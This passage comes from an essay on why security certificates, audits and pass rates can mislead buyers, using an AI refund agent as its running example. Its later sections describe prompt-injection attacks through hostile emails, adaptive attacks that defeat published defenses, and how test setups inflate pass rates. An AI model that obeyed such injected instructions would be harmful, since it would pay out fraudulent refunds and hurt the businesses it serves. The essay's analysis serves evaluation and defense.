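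Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the result "paper safety". The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base were the people most likely to notice what the document left out, but he said they had no part in writing it and very few of them knew it existed.

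The case fits Meyer and Rowan well in one respect, since the regulations demanded a document and the organizations produced one that had little effect on how anybody maintained or flew the aircraft. But anyone who had read BAE Systems' reports closely would have found H73 unresolved, just as a buyer who reads past the opinion in a SOC 2 report may find a serious exception. The document's existence reassured its readers, so they missed the warning in it.

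Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers "invaluable" when people use them properly. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making them short, giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system is safe. *MASSC*, a later British military manual, keeps the safety case and uses the Nimrod's as an example of the pitfalls. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave also advised any organization that outsources work to remain an "intelligent customer" and not to outsource its thinking. For the retailer, that could mean asking the seller which attacks still succeed, as well as for proof that the agent is secure.

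One accident can't show how often safety documents mislead their readers, particularly when people studied it because the document had failed. Safety cases that catch hazards don't lead to public inquiries. But the complaint that safety documents can mislead is an old one. After a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that audits of the railways' safety cases "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence either way on how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

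### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A skeptical retailer might see through all this and still end up with a bad agent. *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, shows how this happens with used cars. Sellers know which cars are lemons and buyers don't, and this difference can drive good cars off the market.

Suppose three refund agents are on sale. They differ only in security, so they let through different amounts of fraud and are worth $100,000, $70,000 and $40,000 to a retailer. They cost their makers $85,000, $60,000 and $30,000. The retailer can't tell them apart, so it will pay no more than their average value, $70,000. The maker of the best agent can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. The average value of the remaining two is $55,000, so the maker of the middle one leaves too. Only the worst agent is left, even though the retailer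 and the maker of the best one would both have gained from a sale at $90,000.

apenwarr (2007), in *Lemon products disrupt the market*, goes through the same steps for security products, in response to Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*. Schneier observed that buyers compared intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for attacks, by the number of attack patterns each one had on file. That number was easy to compare and said little about quality. Vendors therefore had weak incentives to build good products, and those that did tended to "die a quiet and lonely death". This was an expert's impression of the market and not a measurement. Real markets also unravel less completely than the example, because buyers talk to each other and sellers have reputations to protect.

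Grigg's more basic objection, in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, is that Akerlof assumed the seller knows the quality of the goods, but in security the seller often doesn't know it either. A table in Financial Cryptography (2006) classifies markets by who knows the quality. If both sides know, the market is efficient. If only the seller knows, the goods are lemons. If only the buyer knows, as when a person buys health insurance, they are "limes". The table puts security in the fourth group, "silver bullets", where neither side knows.

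Many sellers of agents probably don't know how secure their agents are. A company that has never attacked its own refund agent has no idea how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, so it can show buyers a certificate, sincerely believe the agent is secure, and be wrong. If sellers know how secure their agents are, buyers need a way to make them reveal it, but if they don't, a test is more useful than a disclosure rule because somebody has to find out first.

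In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed how a well-informed seller can prove quality. In one of his examples, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, productive workers gain by getting the schooling, since they net 1.25 instead of 1. Unproductive workers would net only 0.5, so they do better without it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even if the schooling teaches nothing. In *Avoiding Liability*, Shostack describes a signal as a message that is cheap for a high-quality provider to send and expensive for others, and looks for security equivalents of the used-car dealer's warranty.

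For a security badge, let G be the extra profit that the badge brings in. The badge separates secure from insecure sellers if

cost to a secure seller < G < cost to an insecure seller

A security badge distinguishes secure sellers from insecure ones only if it costs the insecure sellers more than they would gain from it, not just more than it costs secure sellers. Suppose the badge requires passing a demanding red-team test, which costs the maker of a secure agent $20,000. The maker of an insecure agent would have to spend $90,000, mostly on repairs. If the badge brings in $50,000, only the first company will want it. If a few large banks start to require the badge and it becomes worth $100,000, both companies will get it, and it will no longer distinguish them.

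If the second company spends the $90,000 on repairs, its agent becomes secure and the badge has reduced risk. But if it finds a way to pass without the repairs, buyers lose a useful signal and gain nothing.

### How far a badge should move the retailer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the product is secure before the retailer sees the artifact, and the posterior odds are those afterward. The likelihood ratio is again the artifact's frequency among secure products divided by its frequency among insecure ones. "Secure" needs a definition, for example that fewer than 1% of hostile emails result in a refund. The percentages below are invented because nobody has published real ones for any artifact that agent sellers use.

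Suppose the retailer thinks an agent is as likely to be secure as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The agent has a badge that 90% of secure products and 80% of insecure products have. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, so the badge raises the probability that the agent is secure from 50% to about 53%. Equivalently, out of 100 secure and 100 insecure products, 170 have the badge, and 90 of those are secure.

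Suppose instead that the agent has passed a test that 80% of secure products and 10% of insecure ones pass. The ratio is 8, and the probability that the agent is secure rises to about 89%. Fewer secure products pass the test than hold the badge, but the test is far more informative because so few insecure products pass it. If the retailer had started at 20%, the badge would have raised its estimate to 22% and the test would have raised it to 67%.

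An artifact persuades without informing if the buyer treats a ratio of 1.125 as though it were 8. The retailer would then be 89% confident in the agent when the evidence justifies only 53%.

The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of insecure products that hold the badge. Once 80% of them have it, the ratio is at most 1.25, even if every secure product has it. A badge therefore becomes weaker evidence as it gets cheaper and a larger share of insecure products can get it. The next table shows this for an imaginary badge as automation and competition lower its cost.

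| Cost of the badge | Secure products with it | Insecure products with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being secure, with badge | Chance of being secure, without badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 86% | 31% |
| $20,000 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| $5,000 | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |

Pelaseyed remarks that SOC 2 reports no longer distinguish a seller now that automation has made them common, which corresponds to a move down this table. The ratio can even fall below 1 if insecure sellers want a badge more than secure ones do. A study of the TRUSTe website privacy seal looked for this effect.

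Collecting more badges helps less than it seems to. Three independent badges, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the retailer's estimate from 50% to 59%. But badges often share a source. If a trust center, a scorecard and a sales deck all rely on the same SOC 2 report, the retailer has seen one piece of evidence three times, and its estimate should still be near 53%.

### When the seller pays the judge

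These ratios depend on how strict the judge is, and the seller usually picks the judge. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate. A judge who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor chooses and pays the licensed commercial laboratory that evaluates its product. The buyer relies on the result but has no say in the choice. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, expected vendors to look for a laboratory that would ask fewer questions, charge less or finish sooner.

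A pass can become much weaker evidence when sellers choose the laboratory. Suppose a strict laboratory passes 80% of secure products and 10% of insecure ones, while a lenient laboratory passes 95% and 70%. If every seller goes to the lenient one, the ratio of the two pass rates drops from 8 to about 1.4, and a pass raises the retailer's estimate that a product is secure from 50% to only 58%.

Shopping around can weaken a test even if every laboratory is strict. Suppose a seller can try up to five equally strict laboratories, with independent results, and reports only a pass. Nearly all secure products will pass at least once, but so will 41% of insecure ones. The ratio of these pass rates falls to 2.4, and the probability that a product with a reported pass is secure falls to 71%. The retailer should ask how many tests the seller commissioned and for the results of the others.

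Some forces discourage leniency. An evaluator known for leniency has little to sell because its passes no longer impress buyers, and a licensing body can remove an evaluator that breaks the rules. Both depend on someone finding out, which may take years, as with the retailer's leaked addresses. A trial in Gujarat, India, tested the argument directly by changing who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Other arrangements have different conflicts of interest, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's combination of certification and insurance.

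The Nimrod case suggests that taking the choice away from the seller would not be enough. QinetiQ was advising the customer, the Ministry of Defence, but still signed off on reports it hadn't read. The project team that relied on QinetiQ also wanted the safety case finished. Similarly, a buyer's compliance officer under pressure to approve a purchase may be no more eager for bad news than the seller.

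### Weak evidence can still be useful

None of these theories implies that paperwork is worthless. A checklist can lead to real repairs, as with the former employees' logins, because the easiest way to pass is often to do the work properly. Decoupling is most tempting where complying is hard and faking it is easy. Revoking a login takes a minute, so nobody gains much by pretending to do it. Making an agent resist hidden instructions is difficult and may be impossible to do completely, while writing a policy about it takes an afternoon. The theories therefore give more reason to distrust a report's claims about prompt injection than its claims about logins.

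When a badge is easy to get, its absence can also be informative. If 99% of secure products and 80% of insecure ones have a SOC 2 report, seeing the report raises the retailer's estimate that a product is secure from 50% to 55%. Learning that a seller has no report lowers the estimate to about 5%, since only 1% of secure products lack one, compared with 20% of insecure ones. A buyer who uses the report only to rule out the worst sellers would be using it well. However, the calculation depends heavily on the 99% figure. If many good startups haven't yet had time for an examination, the same rule will exclude some of the best agents.

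The theories do make different predictions about what researchers should find, some of which are easier to check than others.

| Theory | What it predicts for agent sellers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security theater (Schneier) | Buyers trust an artifact about equally whether or not it tracks attack results, above all for harms they rarely discover | Buyers give more weight to artifacts that track attack results |
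| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Sellers with the same certificates and policies differ widely when someone attacks their agents | Agents from certified sellers consistently resist attacks better |
| Ritual audit (Power) | A clean audit goes with good records but hardly at all with fewer breaches | Companies with clean audits have fewer breaches than similar companies without |
| Safety work (Rae and Provan) | When customers ask for more proof, sellers add more documents than working controls | Working controls increase as fast as the documents |
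| Lemons (Akerlof) | Where buyers can't check security, better-defended agents don't earn higher prices | They earn higher prices anyway |
| Signaling (Spence) | Artifacts that are expensive for insecure sellers to obtain track attack results better than cheap ones | Cheap and expensive artifacts track them equally well |
| Issuer-pays (Anderson) | Auditors report more faults when the seller neither chooses nor pays them | Their reports don't change |

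Power's and Anderson's accounts lead to different reforms. If the main problem is the one Anderson describes, that sellers pay the auditors, an independent fund that assigned and paid auditors would make SOC 2 reports more informative without changing the audit procedure. If it is the one Power describes, that auditors examine records of controls, the same fund would lead auditors to check the same records more strictly, and the retailer still would not know how many hostile emails result in a refund.

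## Experiments on auditors and certifiers

Two research teams have tested companies that certify websites by giving them sites with known flaws and seeing whether the sites passed. A third team repeated measurements made by auditors of polluting factories in India and compared the results. The studies don't cover AI agents, but the party being judged had usually chosen and paid the certifier or auditor, which is a common arrangement.

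### Website security seals

A security seal is a small image that a website, usually an online shop, displays to show visitors that a security company has scanned the site and found no problems. The company rescans the site automatically every day or week and supplies the image from its own server. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten companies, including McAfee, Norton and GoDaddy, that sold seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. The companies advertised mainly with testimonials from customers who said their sales had risen, typically by 5% to 20%, and gave less attention to the number of flaws their scans had found.

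The researchers built an online shop with twelve known flaws and got seals or free trials from eight of the companies. One flaw was a textbook SQL injection, in which an attacker puts a database command into a web address and the site runs it. Only four of the eight scanners found it. The best scanner found 5 of 11 flaws (malware isn't counted for companies that didn't claim to look for it), and two scanners found none. Those two mostly listed open network ports and checked whether certain files were present, which can't reveal mistakes in a shop's own code. Two of the four companies that claimed to look for malware found the malicious files, one only after the researchers gave it direct access to the server.

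These percentages depend on which flaws the researchers planted, and a few were obscure. But three popular scanning programs found 5, 5 and 6 of the same 11 flaws, so most of the seal companies did worse than tools anyone could buy. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. A security tester can tolerate many false alarms, but a seal company's false alarm could remove the seal from a paying customer's site. The companies may therefore have set their scanners to raise few alarms, which also makes them miss more real flaws.

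Next the researchers looked at sites already in business. They found 8,302 with seals and matched 2,238 of them with unsealed sites of the same category and similar popularity. They then checked up to eleven pages on each site for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Three differed significantly between the groups:

| Security practice | What it prevents | Sites with seals | Sites without seals |
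|---|---|---|---|
| HttpOnly cookies | Malicious scripts reading a user's login cookie | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Anti-CSRF tokens | Another website submitting a form in the user's name | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| X-Frame-Options | Another website displaying the page inside its own to trick users into clicking | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Van Goethem and colleagues conclude that sites with seals were no more careful overall than sites without them. That seems right, but the largest difference favored the sites with seals, and it was in the one practice that they note earlier research had linked to fewer break-ins of some types. Seeing a seal should have made a visitor somewhat more confident that the site protected its cookies and less confident that it protected its forms. The comparison also can't show whether buying a seal changed anything, since the two groups may have differed before any site bought one.

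Finally, the researchers asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. The researchers spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. Four of the nine were shops, and at three of those the researchers could order goods or services at any price they liked. To find some of these flaws, they had to register as users and reason about prices, which most of the automated scanners couldn't do. But six of the nine sites also had flaws that were easy to find. At another sealed shop, the word "don't" in the researchers' request for permission caused a database error before any testing began, because the shop's software treated the apostrophe as part of a database command.

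The attacks show that a site could keep its seal with flaws that a moderately motivated attacker would find in a day. But nine volunteers out of 1,000 can't show how common such flaws were among sealed sites, and the researchers didn't attack any unsealed sites for comparison.

### Certificates that never show a failure

Seven of the ten companies made the seal invisible when a site left a flaw unfixed, in some cases after a grace period of up to a week. The site's code still requested the image, but the company's server sent back a transparent one or a single pixel. To a visitor, the site looked as if it had never bought a seal. Norton's seal stayed up even when a scan had found flaws. The other two companies also left the image up, and visitors could find out that the site no longer had a passing result only by clicking on it.

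Suppose 100 of 1,000 shops buy a seal that disappears when a shop fails its security scan, and five of the 100 are currently failing. A shopper sees 95 shops with a seal and 905 without. The security company knows that five of the 905 have a serious flaw, but the shopper can't tell them from the 900 the company never scanned. If the five displayed a red "failed" mark instead, the shopper could avoid them.

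Missing seals could help attackers more than shoppers. Van Goethem and colleagues checked the 8,302 sites every day for two months. The seal disappeared or reappeared at 333 of them and never appeared at another 189, though some of those contracts may have expired. An attacker could run the same check to find sites that probably had an unfixed flaw. The attacker could also buy a seal for their own site, record the scanner's test attacks, and repeat them on the failing sites to find out which one worked.

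The researchers saw no technical solution to this. If a seal changes when a site fails, attackers can use it to choose targets, but if it never changes, it is no evidence that the site is secure. They thought the only solution was for the site's owner to fix each flaw within the grace period.

Sellers of agents face the same problem. If a public page reported that a refund agent obeys instructions in white text, fraudsters would read it too. This is a good reason to delay publishing a flaw until it is fixed, but a weak one for hiding it from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or for deleting the finding after the repair. Superagent's code badge, which displays only safe signals, leaves out more than it needs to withhold from attackers. A certifier could publish each failure once the seller has fixed it, with the dates it was found and fixed. The retailer would then know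 how often the agent had failed and how long the repairs took.

### Scanners for payment cards

Website owners buy seals to attract customers, but a shop that takes card payments online needs a security certificate whether or not its customers care. The major card brands set up the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules and approves companies to scan shops. Shops must pass a scan every quarter to keep their accounts with the banks that process their payments. Unlike the market for seals, this system has a central supervisor, so one might expect its certificates to be stricter.

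For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the Council had approved. They fixed only what each company demanded and ordered new scans until it issued a certificate, then counted the remaining flaws.

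| Scanner | Approved by the Council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Of those, flaws the scanner had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six companies certified a shop that sent customers' login details without encryption. None found either of the shop's two SQL injection flaws, although their traffic showed that they had tried. Such flaws are hard to detect from outside. When the researchers ran four general website scanners on the shop, only one found either flaw.

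The cases in the last column are harder to excuse, because the scanner had found the flaw and the company issued a certificate anyway. For example, all six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to connections from the internet. The Council's guidelines make this an automatic failure, but four of the six companies rated it as minor and let the shop pass, a decision that better scanning would not have changed.

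Price was a poor guide to strictness. Scanner 4 cost $495 a year and used the same scanning system as Scanner 1, which cost $2,995, so the researchers reported a single set of results for both. The strictest company, Scanner 2, had an experimental test for SQL injection that wrongly flagged a feature for switching currencies, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get their certificate. A real shop in that position might well have moved to a more lenient scanner.

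Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of them. The most common must-fix flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a failure to verify that scripts from other companies had not changed, which makes the 86% figure less alarming. Still, 43% of the sites had two or more must-fix flaws. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their scans, since the banks require it, but couldn't confirm this for each one.

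The approved scanners had passed a test that the Council gives every applicant, using its own flawed websites. Rahaman and colleagues warn that scanning companies can gradually learn what a fixed test site contains and pass without being thorough. The Council replied that preventing this was a priority and that it kept changing its tests. It also said it regularly warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers. Such feedback probably catches scanners that are slow or raise false alarms, but a shop that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

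Shops and their banks can't use these results to pick a better scanner, because the results were published without the companies' names. Rahaman and colleagues withheld the names because some of the companies' terms forbid customers to publish test results. Van Goethem and colleagues left the names out of their scanner results to avoid promoting one product over another.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

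The studies of websites suggest that certifiers are lenient, but they can't show that the customer's payment is the cause. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed how auditors got work and were paid, and compared the results with the old system.

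Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm, whose auditors visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the license of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

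The trial covered 473 factories, of which a random half entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

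Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% over it. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

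Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as legal, compared with 56% in the repeat measurements. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining it.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the new system than in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the drop at 28%. Most of the drop was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings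 were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator penalized violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Likewise, a truthful report on a refund agent will lead the seller to fix the agent only if customers are prepared to refuse a bad agent.

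#### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. When the bonuses began a year later, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but they began at the same time for every factory in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

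Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing more work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. A buyer of agents therefore shouldn't assume that paying the auditor from a neutral fund would be enough to reproduce the Gujarat result.

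*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their own towns' finances, but a 2011 reform began replacing this with random assignment, at different times in different towns. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved under random assignment. The effect was larger where auditors had been most at risk of bias toward the mayor, and it grew with the auditors' expertise. Replacing a biased auditor who understands AI agents with an independent one who doesn't may therefore bring only a modest improvement.

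The Gujarat result fits Anderson's prediction that auditors report more faults when the party they audit neither chooses nor pays them, although the repeat checks and bonuses may explain part of the change. The experiment does not test Power's worry that auditors examine records instead of results, because these auditors were supposed to measure the pollution itself.

Gujarat's regulator adopted the reform after the trial. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL adds that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave audit fees to separate guidelines. Duflo and colleagues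 cautioned that the benefits might shrink over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### From factories to agents

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. The measured resistance of an agent to attack depends much more on who attacks it. Suppose one laboratory sends a refund agent 1,000 hostile emails and gets 10 refunds, and a second laboratory sends 1,000 different ones and gets 200. A gap that large in Gujarat would have suggested that the first team had invented its numbers, but both laboratories may have reported honestly, and the second may just have written better emails.

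A second laboratory could still check the first one's honesty by sending the same 1,000 emails to the same version of the agent. Language models can respond differently to the same message, so the second count might be 8 or 13 instead of 10, but a count of 200 would need an explanation. This check would expose a laboratory that had never run its test, though it wouldn't show whether the emails were a good test of the agent.

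The accuracy bonus would work badly for AI agent security. It rewarded auditors for matching the second team's readings, which made sense because those readings were close to the truth. If the second team consists of weak attackers, a laboratory that finds many ways to obtain refunds will look inaccurate and lose its bonus. Paying for each new successful attack would avoid this, but it would give the laboratory a reason to count minor variations as separate attacks.

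Flaws are also easier to plant on a website than in an agent. Researchers could still give certifiers a refund agent with no payment limit, or one that lets any customer open any account, and see which certifiers notice. But most agents will obey some hostile emails and ignore others, so for prompt injection there is no complete list of flaws to compare with a certifier's findings. Researchers could instead submit two versions of the same agent, one with its main defenses removed, and see whether the certifier rates that version clearly worse. A certifier that rates both about the same isn't measuring those defenses.

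In all these settings, the party being examined can cheat. Van Goethem and colleagues added two lines to their shop's server settings that sent a seal company's scanner to a harmless page while everyone else saw the real shop. This hid the shop's flaws from every seal company they tried. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. The seller of a refund agent could similarly switch on stricter rules for emails from a certifier's known addresses. To make this harder, the certifier could send its attacks from ordinary customer accounts at times the seller doesn't know.

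## Tests of agent defenses: what a pass rate means

Suppose the maker of the refund agent tells the retailer that its guardrail "blocks 99% of attacks". To get that figure, someone collected a set of attacks, decided what would count as a success, set the guardrail's sensitivity, and counted how many attacks it blocked. With different choices, the same guardrail could have scored 80% or 100%.

### How a seller arrives at 99%

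The choice of attacks can affect a pass rate more than the quality of the defense does. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents, took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against one of 13 models and tried them on all 13. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A seller can therefore truthfully report an excellent score for a strong model by testing it with attacks collected on a weak one.

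A pass rate also depends on what the test counts as a successful attack and how the attack reaches the model. Some tests count an attack as successful if the model prints a particular phrase, but the retailer cares whether money leaves its account. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found low failure rates when attackers gave the model instructions directly, and higher ones when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The second result is the relevant one for the refund agent because it reads strangers' emails.

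The seller also sets a threshold. A guardrail typically scores each message for how suspicious it looks and blocks those above the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages. A guardrail that blocked every message would stop 100% of attacks, so a block rate means little without the false-alarm rate. This is the share of harmless messages the guardrail blocks, and advertisements often omit it.

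Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 emails a day, one of which is an attack. The guardrail catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It then flags about one attack and 100 harmless emails a day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. An employee who has to review them all may start approving them unread, and if nobody reviews them, 100 customers a day get no answer. The seller could raise the threshold so that the guardrail flags only 0.1% of harmless emails, but there would still be about ten false alarms for each attack, and the guardrail would probably miss more attacks.

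### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defense and changes the attacks to get past it, as a fraudster would.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some attacks came from programs that generated an attack and revised it based on the result. Others came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

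| Defense | How it works | Earlier or static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Draw the model's attention back to the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from a secret task | Near zero | Attackers got past it in every case |

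The team also tested four guardrails. Attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past each of the other three more than 90% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked so ordinary that a guardrail could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless messages.

Data Sentinel's developers had already run adaptive attacks on it, but weaker ones. When a seller's report says the attacks were "adaptive", the retailer therefore also needs to know how hard the attackers tried and how good they were. On a subset of the cases, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time.

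The defenses may still be useful despite these results, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each one regardless of the resources required. They gave their attack programs plenty of computing power and, when attacking guardrails, access to the guardrail's confidence score after each try, which an ordinary fraudster wouldn't have. They consider guardrails useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defenses, because they tested different defenses on different tasks.

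Work from 2026 mostly supports them. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defenses on five models and finds that static tests often make defenses look better than they are. Many of the ten either remained insecure or stopped the agent from doing much of its job. Agents with loosely specified tasks were especially vulnerable. The retailer's agent has such a task, because "deal with this email" lets a stranger's email determine what the agent should do.

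*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, which had all done well in static tests. Nasr and colleagues had achieved success rates of 71% to 96% against the same three, so the result depends heavily on who attacks and which model they attack. The gap between the 2026 paper's static and adaptive results is also partly due to selection, because the static tests cover 420 cases and the adaptive tests cover only 40, taken from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

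A failed attack can also mislead. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defense with a published adaptive attack program, but in most setups the program had no successful attacks to learn from. The paper therefore doesn't count the result as a pass. It states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks. As with a demo, the retailer should ask whether the same attacks worked with the defense off.

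### One model, 3% or 91%

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes prompt injection results in its system cards. For the July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5, an attack program made by Gray Swan got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. In the September card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 2.68% for Opus 5. The figure probably rose mainly because the later test included a safety feature that passes some requests to an older, less robust model.

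Gray Swan then built a stronger version of its program, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 tasks, 90.93% of the new version's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, guardrail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

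Opus 5 appeared safer than Fable 5.1 in the older results but less safe against the stronger attacker. A weak test can therefore mislead a buyer about which product is safer, as well as about how safe each one is.

The guardrail also helped Opus 5 more than Sonnet 5, cutting successful attacks by about 80% on Opus 5 but only about 19% on Sonnet 5. Even with the guardrail on, the attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 Opus 5 tasks. A seller could describe this same Opus 5 result as "82% of attacks blocked" by counting attempts, or as "every task compromised" by counting tasks.

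Every successful attack in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 came through the older model that took over some of its requests. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The company had added this handover to prevent misuse in cyberattacks, but the handover made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. A test of the model alone would have missed this, so the retailer should ask for results from the complete agent in the setup it will use.

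Anthropic regards the stronger test as a useful stress test but not as a forecast, because the attack program had practiced on the same tasks used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is good when one company runs the agent internally. It is weaker for a refund agent that hundreds of shops use, because a fraudster could open an account with the agent's seller and practice there unnoticed.

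Pass rates also depend on the type of work the agent does. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A seller could truthfully quote the coding result to a customer whose agent would work on screen.

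Such figures also go out of date quickly. By November 11, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was already reviewing the card for Fable 5.1's successor.

### From one attempt to many

A 1% success rate sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of obtaining a refund, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

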